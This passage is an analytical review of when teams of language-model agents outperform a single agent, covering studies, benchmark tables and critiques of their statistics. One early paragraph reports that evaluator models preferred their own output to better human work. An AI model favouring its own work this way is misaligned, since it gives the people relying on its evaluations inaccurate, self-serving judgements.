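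A model can do well on general tests of agents and still judge research proposals poorly. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol were among the leaders on such tests, but Baig and colleagues found that they scored near chance on *TASTE*. *TASTE* has only 92 pairs, so each score has a margin of error of about 10 points and the ranking of the models means little.

Models do better when research has a measurable result. *TasteVal* (2026) tested how well models design experiments of this kind, and the best model, Opus 5.5, beat the human experts. This suggests that the weakness on *TASTE* doesn't extend to all research judgement, although *TasteVal* tests making proposals more than judging them.

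An evaluator may also favour its own work. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, that models preferred their own output to better work by humans. In a team of several models, an evaluator could pass over a better proposal because another model wrote it. If one model writes all the proposals and also evaluates them, this bias has less effect on the choice, but the evaluator is likely to miss the proposers' mistakes.

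## When does a team beat a single agent?

A team is worth its cost only if it does better than one agent working alone. It usually does better when the work splits into parts that several agents can do at once, or when no single agent can open all the documents. It usually does worse when each step depends on the one before. Much of the advantage in published comparisons shrinks or disappears when the single agent can use as much computation as the team.

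The broadest comparison comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested a single agent and four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The first version covered 180 combinations of model, design and benchmark, and a 2026 revision covered 260. The study also appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026).

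### One agent and four teams

The five designs were:

- Single: one agent works in a loop for up to 10 turns.
- Independent: three agents work separately, and an aggregator joins their outputs end to end.
- Centralized: an orchestrator divides the work among three agents and checks their results, for up to five rounds.
- Decentralized: three agents exchange answers over three rounds of debate and settle on one.
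- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the agents, which can also send each other some messages.

The independent team is a broadcast hub with the weakest possible aggregator, which only concatenates answers. Kim and colleagues chose it to isolate the effect of working in parallel, so its poor results are not evidence against a hub that combines answers by voting or synthesis. The centralized team resembles the lead-agent design in BMW Agents, with checking added. In the decentralized team, every agent reads every answer, as on a plain blackboard, but the team has no control unit and no shared entries to correct.

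Kim and colleagues compared teams with single agents but left out blackboards, so their study can't show whether a blackboard works better than a hub. They thought blackboards were of limited use with language models because classical ones assume structured messages. LbMAS is a counterexample, since its agents write ordinary prose on the board.

### Results by task

The table shows the average percentage of tasks that each design completed. The last column gives the range across all four teams, including the hybrid, as a change relative to the single agent.

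| Task | Single | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized | Change, worst to best team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 55 | 63.1 | 60.9 | +57% to +80.8% |
| Web browsing | 31.8 | 21 | 32 | 34.7 | -35% to +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | 56 | 62.1 | 66.4 | -11% to +5.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | 35.0 | 27.8 | 32.2 | -19% to +2% |
| Software repair | 52.2 | 44.4 | 50.6 | 49.4 | -15% to -2% |
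| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8 | 17.0 | 28.2 | 33.2 | -70% to -39% |

Relative changes can make small differences look large. The 80.8 percent gain in finance is 28 percentage points, which is far too large to be luck. The 9.2 percent gain in web browsing is 2.9 points, with a standard error of about 2, so it may be chance. In software repair, each model attempted 20 tasks, and the losses are also small enough to be noise. The clear results are the gain in finance, the loss in Minecraft and the independent team's failure at web browsing.

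The agents' logs may explain why the finance and Minecraft results differed so much. To make a diorite wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six pieces of diorite on the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, a second to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Assigning the first two jobs to separate agents was pointless, because looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent could already see the inventory.

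On a finance question about a merger, a single agent searched the news, then company filings, and then one topic at a time for several more turns, but its research was still too narrow. The centralized team assigned regulation and news to one agent, filings to another, and the effects on operations to a third. The orchestrator then combined their findings.

The question about suppliers A and B is mostly like the finance tasks, since agents can research prices, deliveries and press reports in parallel. Only the recount of late deliveries requires two agents to compare their findings.

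### What the comparison held equal

Kim and colleagues gave all five designs the same models, tools and task prompts. They also built them with the same software, which removes differences between frameworks as a source of confusion. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) found that frameworks running the same model took between 1.1 and 62 times as long as a direct call to it.

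It is much less clear whether the designs had equal computation. The paper's main text describes equal limits on total turns and equal numbers of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per attempt, but its appendix gives unequal turn limits. The single agent could take 10 turns. The decentralized team could take 27, with three agents each taking three turns in each of three rounds. The centralized team could take 45, not counting the orchestrator's turns.

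The single agent averaged 7.2 turns, the independent team 11.4, the decentralized team 26.1, the centralized team 27.7 and the hybrid team 44.3. The study's "overhead" figures, which run from 58 percent for the independent team to 515 percent for the hybrid, are the percentage increases in turns over the single agent. The centralized team must also have used about three times as many tokens as the single agent, because it succeeded about as often on average but had less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens.

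This weakens the finance result, because some of the gain may have come from the extra work rather than from how the team divided it. It makes the losses in Minecraft more convincing, since the teams did worse despite taking more turns. It also makes it harder to accept Kim and colleagues' explanation that coordination used up a fixed budget. Perhaps splitting the task caused the losses, since an agent in a centralized team had to report back after three turns, which is awkward when the steps must happen in order.

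### The 45 percent threshold

The study's best-known rule of thumb is that adding agents stops paying once a single agent succeeds on about 45 percent of tasks. It comes from an equation that Kim and colleagues fitted to all 260 results. Let $z$ be the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The equation makes the benefit of more agents proportional to

$$0.040 - 0.236\,z$$

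The effect of adding agents is zero at $z \approx 0.17$, which the paper converts to a success rate of about 45 percent. Extra agents help below that point and hurt above it.

The threshold is very imprecise. The 0.040 estimate has a 95 percent interval from -0.074 to 0.155, so the true value could easily be zero or negative. Across that interval, with the 0.236 held fixed, the threshold ranges from 0.31 standard deviations below average to 0.66 above. If single-agent scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, that range would span about 19 points.

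The 0.236 is also uncertain. Its p-value is 0.004 in the basic analysis but 0.105 when the analysis accounts for correlation between results from the same benchmark. Kim and colleagues still call the threshold their most robust finding, because the coefficient for the single agent's score remains significant after both of their statistical corrections. But that coefficient is positive, which shows that designs score higher on tasks where a single agent scores higher. This would be true even if teams never stopped helping.

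The individual scores that Kim and colleagues published allow a more direct check. They cover nine models on software repair and command-line tasks, which gives 18 pairs of model and benchmark. In the nine pairs where the single agent scored 45 percent or more, the four teams' average was always lower. In the other nine, the teams' average was higher in six and lower in three. Chance would produce part of this pattern anyway, because with only 20 tasks per pair, a lucky run can lift a single agent above 45 percent and make every team look worse by comparison.

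The rule also has exceptions by task. Single agents completed 62.9 percent of the office tasks, yet the decentralized team did slightly better. On command-line tasks, single agents completed only 34.4 percent, and three of the four teams did worse. A single agent that already succeeds more than half the time is hard to improve on, so the threshold is useful as a warning against using a team. It is less useful as a sign that a team will help, because a team may fail for the same reasons as a single agent.

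### Error amplification and the equation's predictions

Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams only 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, taken from the logs, of the extra work caused by coordination failures. They can't mean that independent agents make 17 times as many mistakes as a single agent, which already fails about half the time. Even as a measure of extra work, the 17.2 is puzzling, because the study's count of error types includes no coordination failures for independent agents, which don't coordinate.

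Kim and colleagues estimate that teams fail about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. The ratio varies by task and team design, from 0.57 for the centralized team in finance to 1.92 for the independent team in Minecraft.

In the fitted equation, error amplification had no significant effect on its own (p = 0.658) or in combination with the number of tools (p = 0.332), but its effect in combination with the single agent's score was significant (p = 0.022). However, the study measured amplification, overhead and similar quantities once per design and used the same values on every benchmark. Five designs give too few distinct values to separate the effects of these quantities.

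The full equation explains only about 37% of the variation in success in results held out from the fitting (cross-validated $R^2$ = 0.373). A much simpler equation with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so all the detailed measurements of coordination together add about one percentage point.

The equation did better at ranking designs, picking the best of the five for 87 percent of held-out configurations. These were new combinations of model and design on benchmarks that the equation had already been fitted to, although Kim and Liu (2026) call them "unseen tasks" in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a summary for Google's research blog. The 87 percent figure therefore isn't a reliable estimate of how well the equation would do on a new kind of task.

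The evidence for the study's warning about tasks with many tools is weak for similar reasons. The p-value rises from 0.002 to 0.205 under the stricter analysis, and the decentralized team did best on the office tasks, which had the most tools of any benchmark.

### One agent with the same budget

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, limited computation more strictly. They gave a single agent and five team designs the same maximum number of thinking tokens, which are the tokens a model writes while reasoning before it answers. Each team had to divide its allowance among its members. The questions required several linked facts, such as a person's birthplace and then the river that runs through it.

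The table shows the percent accuracy of the single agent and three of the teams, averaged over four models and two benchmarks. The sequential team follows a plan one step at a time. In the ensemble, several agents answer separately and a judge picks one answer, so this design is a hub with an evaluator.

| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate | Ensemble with a judge |
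|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

The single agent scored highest at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for any design to reason properly. But its lead over debate was only 0.6 points at 10,000 tokens. The ensemble needed a large budget to catch up, presumably because each member's share of a smaller one was too little. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four models, debate beat the standard single agent on the harder benchmark by 3 to 5 points at every budget from 500 tokens up. Prompting the single agent to think for longer closed much of that gap.

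Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to win. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $C$ everything the single agent can read, and $M$ the messages that a team writes from $C$. Then

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. Messages can't contain more information about the answer than the text they came from, and a summary usually loses some.

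The argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of everything it reads. Tran and Kiela tested this by damaging the text. When they replaced 70 percent of its tokens with random ones, the sequential team overtook the single agent, but adding irrelevant sentences didn't have this effect. The argument also assumes that one agent is allowed to read everything, which isn't the case in the supplier example.

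### Elaborate teams against a simple vote

Other studies compare teams with a stronger baseline, a vote over several answers from one model. This baseline is called a single agent, but it is close to a simple hub. When an elaborate team loses to it, that is evidence against elaborate coordination, not against hubs.

*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared a vote among five answers with six systems that design agent teams automatically. The vote generally did as well or better, and the automatically designed teams often cost about ten times as much. The main exception was very hard mathematics, where teams built on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored clearly higher.

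They then wrote a task in which each question is to find which investor could have reached a profit target first or last, given a month of share prices for several companies and a list of the investors' trades. Agents can work on each investor separately, so the task ought to suit a team. The automatic teams still lost to the vote, but a team that the researchers designed by hand beat both with most of the models. It used one agent to find prices, another to do the sums, and ordinary software to assign the work and compare the results.

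Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalysed nine studies to see how much the choice of baseline mattered. Teams beat a single answer from one model in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these they lost their lead when the baseline combined several answers. On average, teams scored 4.2 points lower than baselines that either combined several answers or matched the team on some resource. Counting only the resource-matched baselines, the gap was 1.2 points.

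These averages don't describe the whole field, because six of the nine studies set out to question the value of teams. The nine also include work by Kim, by Tran and Kiela, by Jwalapuram and by Choi, so the reanalysis isn't independent evidence. One of the nine, *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), favors teams. It plotted accuracy against computing time for debate, Mixture-of-Agents and voting, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi puts its teams about 2 points ahead with comparable compute, based on two configurations. By contrast, *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that agents correcting their own work alone did better than copies of the same model debating without guidance.

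Sajjadi Mohammadabadi identifies three situations in which communication can still raise accuracy: when the agents hold different information, when an outside check can separate good changes from bad ones, or when the agents run different models that make different mistakes. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review, similarly finds that using a team is easiest to justify when the agents differ in something real, such as their permissions, sensors or owners.

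Giving agents different information helps only if they share it. In one *PACE* experiment, five agents each saw four shared facts that pointed to a wrong answer and two private facts that pointed to the right one. When the agents debated, they chose correctly 18 percent of the time, less than the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly 92.5 percent of the time. All five agents mentioned both of their private facts in only 6 percent of the questions. The model was small, with 8 billion parameters, and agents using a stronger model would probably share more. But the supplier team would fail in the same way if its contracts agent left out the clause.

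### A team that won at a similar cost

*AgentRadio* (Ren, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest recent result for a team. The test was 124 questions about large software projects, which an agent answers by running the software and tracing what it does. Four agents running Claude Opus 4.6 explore the code, agree on how to split the question, work on their parts, review each other's findings and approve a final answer. A server stores their messages, and a background process delivers any message that mentions an agent to that agent between steps. This design combines a hub's notifications with a shared record that agents can read in full.

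| Design | Questions answered correctly | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 32.3% | $2.96 |
| Best of six separate runs by one agent | 37.9% | $17.76 |
| Four agents that split the work | 39.5% | $5.38 |
| Four agents that also negotiate and review | 51.6% | $15.59 |
| The same, with messages arriving during the work | 62.1% | $19.45 |

The second row is meant to match the full team's budget, but it is a weak use of the money. Ren and colleagues kept the best of six complete runs instead of merging the answers, so the extra spending mostly gave the single agent six chances at a lucky run. An answer counted as correct only if it contained every required fact, about 12 per question, and the single agent already supplied 84 percent of those facts. Merging the six answers could well have filled many of the gaps.

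The last two rows are a better comparison because the team and its procedure are almost the same in both. Letting agents receive messages while they work raised accuracy by 10.5 points and cost a quarter more. The team with this change correctly answered 15 questions that the other team missed, and missed 2 that the other team got right.

For example, one question required server logs that the software doesn't print by default. In the run without live messages, an agent found the setting that turns the logs on but never told the others, and the team agreed on a wrong conclusion. In the run with live messages, an agent turned on the logs for the whole team and posted what they contained, and the answer included all 16 required facts instead of 11.

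### Do these results hold for newer models?

Kim and colleagues' main comparison used models from 2025 or earlier, but they also tested three newer ones on web browsing. The best team raised GPT-5.2's score from 45 to 48 percent, Gemini 3 Pro's from 36 to 50 and Gemini 3 Flash's from 34 to 48. With about 100 questions per model, the first gain is too small to distinguish from chance, and picking the best of four teams inflates the other two. Still, these results show no sign that teams stop helping as models improve. The equation wrongly predicted that the hybrid would win with each of the three models.

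Tran and Kiela tested a single agent and a sequential team on several generations of Gemini, without a limit on thinking. Both designs became more accurate with newer versions, and the single agent usually stayed slightly ahead. The blackboard team that He and colleagues built on a 2026 model fits this pattern on graduate-level science. The 2025 results therefore seem to hold for newer models on questions that fit comfortably in one context window.

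Longer tasks may favor a team. An agent uses its context less well as the context fills up, and under Tran and Kiela's theory a team can win when that happens. The single agent in the study by Kim and colleagues took about seven turns, whereas the best agents run hundreds of commands to answer one of the software questions used by Ren and colleagues.

Any threshold also depends on the model and the task, so it changes as models improve. A single agent running Claude Opus 4.8, the successor to the model in the team of four, answered 57.2 percent of the same software questions, almost as many as the team. By the 45 percent rule, four agents running Opus 4.8 should gain little or nothing over one. Ren and colleagues didn't test that team, but doing so would be a good check on the rule.

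## Which design is more accurate, and on which tasks?

Neither design is more accurate on every task. When every agent can read the whole question, a hub that takes a vote has usually done at least as well as a blackboard. When agents hold different facts, a blackboard can beat a vote, although accuracy depends more on what the agents write on the board than on having a board.

None of the studies below compares a blackboard with a hub whose aggregator writes a synthesis while keeping the model, tasks and budget the same. *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) criticises earlier research more generally for comparing a small, fixed set of hand-made designs. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that changed one part of a team, such as who receives a request or whether agents can read each other's notes, so it matters what each experiment held fixed.

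### A blackboard against a vote

He and colleagues came closest to a direct test by comparing blackboard teams with a vote that used the same number of output tokens, since such a vote is the simplest hub with an aggregator. On questions that every agent could read in full, the blackboard beat the vote only when the team also had a stronger evaluator. When a 27-billion-parameter model chose among answers from a blackboard team of 9-billion-parameter agents, the team beat the vote on all four benchmarks where the researchers tried this. The gain may have come from the larger model, which might have chosen just as well among answers from agents working without a board.

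The result is different when the agents hold different facts. He and colleagues tested this on HiddenBench, a set of 65 decisions. In each decision, four agents share facts that point to a wrong option, and each agent also has private facts that point to the right option only when combined with the others' private facts. The supplier example is similar.

The table shows how often each team was right. The third column gives the chance that at least one independent agent gets the right answer when the independent agents together have the same budget as the team. A vote or an evaluator that picks from those agents' answers can't do better than this. The last column gives the team's budget as the number of independent agents that would together use the same number of output tokens.

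| Team of four agents | Right | Ceiling for independent agents | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackboard | 36.9% | 70.0% | 8.6 |
| Debate, two rounds | 68.8% | 70.3% | 8.8 |
| Debate, three rounds, with a hint that the facts are split | 84.1% | 73.2% | 11.1 |
| Shared record with every agent's facts attached | 88.1% | 69.1% | 7.9 |
| Agents forward only their private facts | 95.9% | 64.9% | 6.2 |

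The blackboard beat the vote among independent agents because most of those agents followed the shared facts to the wrong option and outvoted the rest. But the blackboard's score of 36.9 percent was still poor, and a perfect evaluator choosing among the independent agents' answers would have scored 70 percent. He and colleagues explain that agents in the blackboard and debating teams posted conclusions drawn from partial facts, and that other agents adopted those conclusions in place of the facts they lacked.

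Agents that forwarded facts did much better on a smaller budget. They matched a single agent with every fact and the same budget, which was right 94.2 percent of the time. But in the shared record, the facts came with agents' comments, and some comments argued for the wrong option persuasively enough to mislead an agent that had all the evidence.

A blackboard that accepts only forwarded facts also beat the ceiling when He and colleagues ran it. A hub could deliver the same facts to every subscriber, so these results are a better guide to what agents should send than to which design to use. In the supplier example, the records agent should send its list of late orders with their dates, not just a recommendation.

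He and colleagues also tested a team that resembles a hub with a synthesising aggregator. One agent could read everyone's facts, while the others gave up their chance to read. This team was right 86.3 percent of the time with a budget of 11.3 agents, compared with 36.9 percent for the blackboard. The comparison is uneven, because the central agent read facts while the blackboard's agents read conclusions, and the central agent's team also used about a third more tokens.

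Without being told to, some teams choose one agent to collect the facts. In one experiment, each agent could read a single message or give that right to a teammate. In about a third of the runs, teams of Qwen3.8-27B agents gave one member enough reading rights to see every fact. Allowing these transfers raised accuracy from 49.6 to 67.7 percent, and adding a planning round before the reading began raised it to 82.2 percent. Five other models rarely or never gave one agent this role. A developer who wants one agent to collect the facts should therefore assign the job.

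The equal budgets in these comparisons count only the tokens that agents write. Agents sharing a blackboard also read each other's messages, which voting agents don't, so the blackboard would compare less favorably if the budgets included tokens read.

### Finding the right documents

When a collection of documents is too large for any agent to read in full, a team can be much more accurate if it divides the reading. He et al. tested this with DocSweep, a task in which every agent can open every document but the answer depends on many of them. Four agents that organised themselves were right 20 percent of the time, because they kept opening the same documents. A team with three readers, each with its own share of the documents, and a fourth agent that combined their findings was right 93 percent of the time.

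The second team is effectively a hub with an aggregator, but most of its advantage seems to come from assigning the documents. When the model wrote its own instructions for the team in advance, they also divided up the documents, and accuracy reached 86.1 percent.

Assigning work is harder when no agent has an overview of what the files contain. Salemi and colleagues studied this with data-science questions. One asks for a patient's age, which is in one spreadsheet, while the score that identifies the patient is in another. Their system groups related files by name and gives each group to a helper, which studies its files before any question arrives. Another helper searches the web. A main agent works on the question for up to ten steps and can ask the helpers for information.

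The study compared two ways for the main agent to ask for help. In one, the main agent is an orchestrator that picks a helper by name and gives it a job. In the other, the main agent posts a request to all the helpers, and each decides whether it can contribute. Both used the same model, the same helpers and a limit of ten steps. The table shows the average percentage of questions solved on three benchmarks, including results for two methods that don't use file helpers.

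| Method | Qwen3-Coder | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model with all the files in its input | 1.2 | 4.3 | 7.7 | 4.1 |
| Software retrieves the five best-matching files | 3.9 | 14.5 | 18.5 | 23.0 |
| Orchestrator assigns requests to helpers | 5.0 | 14.5 | 24.0 | 27.6 |
| Helpers volunteer | 7.9 | 16.5 | 28.5 | 31.4 |

Volunteering scored highest with all four models. Salemi and colleagues report relative gains of 13 to 57 percent over the best alternative, which amount to 2.0 to 4.5 percentage points. The 57 percent gain is a rise from 5.0 to 7.9 percent of questions solved.

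They also measured how well each method found the right files, using Gemini 2.5 Pro. Recall is the share of the needed files that a method found, and precision is the share of the files it used that were needed. F1 combines the two into one score between 0 and 1.

| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 | F1 on KramaBench | F1 on DSBench | F1 on DA-Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 0.229 | 0.324 | 0.247 | 0.401 | 0.034 | 0.307 |
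| Orchestrator | 0.482 | 0.647 | 0.513 | 0.596 | 0.358 | 0.584 |
| Volunteers | 0.533 | 0.699 | 0.561 | 0.603 | 0.438 | 0.643 |

Better file-finding doesn't explain the whole gain. On KramaBench, the two teams found files about equally well, yet the volunteers' team solved 37.5 percent of the questions and the orchestrator's 32.2 percent. On the wildfire questions, the orchestrator's team scored higher at finding files (0.576 against 0.495) but solved fewer questions (59.0 percent against 62.9). Hearing from several helpers may also have taught the main agent how to use the files. Volunteers send code for loading a file and advice on cleaning the data, and in one published example three of the eight helpers replied to a request with such details.

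The advantage tended to grow with the size of the collection. The astronomy questions in KramaBench come with 1,556 files, and the score on them with Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 8.5 to 18.0 percent, an improvement of 112 percent. Salemi and colleagues report an improvement of 211 percent, which is roughly the new score as a percentage of the old one.

Salemi and colleagues call their system a blackboard, but it works more like a publish-subscribe hub. Every helper receives the request, and no control unit chooses who acts. The researchers kept the helpers from reading each other's replies so that they wouldn't influence one another. The main agent then combines the replies into one answer, as an aggregator does. So the study is good evidence for broadcasting a request when nobody knows which helper has the relevant file, but it provides little evidence on the value of a board that everyone reads.

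Using volunteers also cost more. In a sample of 50 KramaBench questions, each question cost about 1.8 times as much with volunteers as with an orchestrator, although both took a little over two minutes. With the same budget, an orchestrator could have asked more helpers about each question, which might have narrowed the gap.

### Sharing notes during the work

Agents on a real blackboard can use each other's findings while they work, unlike the helpers that answer a broadcast. Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, tested whether this helps on 33 cybersecurity challenges. They ran four agent systems in parallel on each challenge, once without communication and once with a file of shared notes. All four systems had the same model and time limit, and each run stopped as soon as one system had a verified solution.

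| Arrangement | Solved | Total time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single systems (two tied) | 15 of 33 | 18.4 and 26.8 hours | $1,713 and $5,122 |
| Four systems, no communication | 17 of 33 | 24.0 hours | $7,322 |
| Four systems with shared notes | 19 of 33 | 20.2 hours | $5,480 |

The experiment's design is useful because the final answer was chosen the same way with and without the notes. But a difference of two challenges could easily be luck. Results varied between runs even without any communication. When the four systems ran in parallel instead of separately, one challenge went from unsolved to solved and another from solved to unsolved.

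The records of which systems used the notes weaken the case further. For three of the four systems, the number of challenges they were first to solve was the same with the notes as without them. The fourth was first to solve two challenges without the notes and four with them, which accounts for the whole improvement, but it never read or wrote a note. The shared notes could therefore have helped it only indirectly, if at all.

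The paper's account of the gains also contains a mistake. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues list five challenges that the team gained with shared notes and one that it lost, which would bring the total to 21 instead of 19. Even if the list were right, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 22 percent of the time.

The savings in time and money probably come from solving two more challenges. Without communication, a solved challenge took 5.7 minutes on average and an unsolved one 83.8 minutes, since the systems kept trying until the time limit. Those two solutions would therefore save about 2.6 of the 3.8 hours.

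Ren and colleagues' experiment with live messages is much stronger evidence that sharing findings during the work can help. It gained 15 questions and lost 2, a split that chance would produce less than 1 percent of the time. But their system was part hub and part shared record, so the result doesn't show that agents have to exchange findings on a board.

### Letting workers question each other

Agents can also message particular teammates, without broadcasting everything or pasting the whole board into every input. Peng, Zhang and colleagues built a mixed design of this kind in *BusMA* (2026). Each worker has its own tools, such as web search or a program for running code, and keeps its notes private. When it needs help, it messages one named agent and labels the message as a discussion, a challenge, guidance or a request for an explanation. The software stores all these messages in a shared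 history. A chair, which has no tools, picks the first worker, reads the history whenever a worker adds to it, and writes the final answer.

BusMA delivers messages like a hub and stores a record like a blackboard, but normally only the chair sees the full record. Workers also decide whom to contact next; in a blackboard system, the control unit decides this. The chair acts as an aggregator because it writes the answer from the workers' findings.

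Peng and colleagues compared BusMA with four other frameworks on 12 benchmarks covering images, mathematics and general knowledge. All the frameworks used the same underlying model, and BusMA ran one agent at a time so that working in parallel wouldn't affect the comparison. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Framework | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| BusMA | 68.6 | 76.3 |
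| OctoTools | 63.8 | 73.8 |
| SmolAgents | 61.1 | 70.1 |
| LangGraph | 56.3 | 67.0 |
| AutoGen | 52.5 | 58.1 |

The averages cover 2,400 questions per model, so BusMA's 4.8-point lead with DeepSeek-V3 is unlikely to be luck. Its 2.5-point lead with Gemini is less certain, because half of it comes from one set of olympiad mathematics problems, on which OctoTools scored 53.5 percent while AutoGen and SmolAgents scored 66 and 67 percent.

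Results on individual benchmarks are much noisier, because each has only 200 questions. The difference between two scores near 70 percent then has a standard error of about 4.6 points. BusMA beat the best rival in 18 of 24 comparisons, but only three of these leads are more than twice their standard error. Two are on Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. An agent can check a proposed solution with simple arithmetic, so a challenge from a teammate should be useful here. The third is on a set of visual puzzles, where BusMA's lead disappeared when the model was Gemini.

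Comparing whole frameworks can't show which feature helped, since they also differ in their prompts and tools. In a more informative experiment, Peng and colleagues changed BusMA itself, replacing the chair with a manager that assigns tasks and collects results, and stopping the workers from writing to each other. With Gemini, accuracy fell from 76.0 to 71.5 percent on visual puzzles, from 79.0 to 72.0 on mathematics with diagrams, and from 69.5 to 68.0 on graduate-level science. It is encouraging that all three scores fell, but none of the drops, of 9, 14 and 3 questions, would be convincing alone. Because the experiment changed both the central agent's instructions and the workers' ability to write to each other, it can't separate their effects.

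On GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require browsing the web and working with files, BusMA answered 48.5 percent correctly and the best rival 44.2 percent, a difference of seven questions. Both teams used the same browsing agent.

Being able to question a teammate doesn't help if nobody can check the answer. In one science question, the agents had to identify which of several molecules has C3h symmetry. BusMA's web agent searched for each molecule and wrongly reported that triisopropyl borate has it. The chair had no search tool and couldn't check the claim, so it submitted the option that the web agent had presented with more confidence. A blackboard would have shown the false claim to more agents, but that would have helped only if one of them could test it.

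### Agreement among many agents

The designs so far had small teams, and most had a central agent that could settle disagreements. A larger team without one has to reach agreement through messages alone. Orogat and colleagues studied this in their MAFBench suite, using coordination puzzles in which an agent can exchange messages only with its direct neighbors in a network. They varied the network's topology and the number of agents, from 4 to 100, while keeping the model and prompts the same.

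Each puzzle got a limit on rounds based on the network's diameter $D$, the largest number of links that a message must cross to get from one agent to another. The maximum was

$$T = 2D + 1$$

In a fully connected network every agent is one link from every other, so $D = 1$ and the team gets three rounds. A sparse network with a diameter of seven gets 15 rounds. Information therefore has time to cross any network and return.

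In the consensus puzzle, all the agents have to settle on the same value, and only the fully connected team did so consistently. With 100 agents, it needed three rounds and 2.6 million tokens. The other networks used at least 5.7 million tokens at that size and still failed, because clusters of agents settled on different values and never merged. The fully connected team used fewer tokens because it finished so quickly, even though full connection is often thought to use more.

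Seeing everyone's messages did not help when agents needed only local information. In the colouring puzzle, where neighbours must choose different colours, several sparse networks of 100 agents got at least 97 percent of the way to a valid solution. In the matching puzzle, where agents must form pairs, a sparse network of 50 agents with a few well-connected members scored 0.68, while a fully connected one scored 0.24. Part of that gap may come from the time limit, because the sparse network had 11 rounds and the fully connected one had three.

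Full connection also failed when agents had to choose a leader, with exactly one claiming the role, except in very small teams. Presumably, an agent that sees everyone's claims still doesn't know whether to give way. A blackboard's control unit or a hub's controller could settle this by picking an agent.

Orogat and colleagues left shared state out of these tests because agents reading one common store would all have the same view, whatever the shape of their network. That choice was sensible for a study of topology, but it means they didn't test a blackboard. The fully connected network is the nearest substitute, since its members see everything. A blackboard could provide the same view with one entry per agent instead of a link between every pair, so it might well reach consensus too, but Orogat and colleagues leave that question to future work. They also ran each configuration only once.

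A team can agree on a wrong answer, so consensus doesn't guarantee accuracy. A hub with an aggregator doesn't need its responders to agree. If 60 agents answer B and 40 answer A, the aggregator can choose B by majority vote without another round of messages.

### Combining whole designs

An aggregator has a harder job when each responder sends a long document. *LLM Consortium for Software Design Refinement* (Kanamarlapudi and K, 2026) compared 12 methods of producing software designs, such as those for a billing system or an editor that several people can use at once. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the designs, using each method five times on each of eight tasks. Three AI judges scored the results from 1 to 5 on 12 qualities, including error handling and the structure of the data. The paper reports 520 runs, although 12 methods, eight tasks and five repetitions make 480.

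The table shows the average score and the cost per run for eight of the arrangements. The average gives each of the two Claude judges double weight.

| Arrangement | Score | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer demands rewrites, up to five rounds | 4.64 | $0.43 |
| A different model reviews the design | 4.61 | $0.27 |
| Three specialists comment and the author revises | 4.55 | $0.18 |
| One agent, one attempt | 4.51 | $0.08 |
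| Debate, with a judge that writes a synthesis | 4.35 | $0.15 |
| Three separate designs, merged using the scoring criteria | 4.33 | $0.34 |
| Three separate designs, merged without guidance | 3.75 | $0.34 |
| Three separate designs, "dialectical" merge | 3.66 | $0.33 |

All three merging teams did worse than one agent working alone and cost more than four times as much. The aggregator received about 25,000 tokens of designs and wrote 4,200 to 5,200 tokens. In one case it merged three designs of about 33,000 characters each into one of 20,420 characters. In another, it dropped the whole section on error handling. A shorter design has less room to satisfy 12 criteria, so some of the low scores may reflect missing sections more than bad ideas.

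Kanamarlapudi and K's results don't fully support their conclusion that merging in parallel is "fundamentally broken". Giving the aggregator the scoring criteria recovered about three quarters of the gap between an unguided merge and a single agent. They didn't test an aggregator that had to write at full length, or one that could question the agents whose work it was merging.

The specialist panel gives more support for using a hub. It scored slightly above the single agent and cost about half as much as a merge. The panel also sends the same material to three agents and collects their replies, but the replies are comments on one draft, and a single author decides how to use them. A hub can therefore help with a long document if one agent remains responsible for the text.

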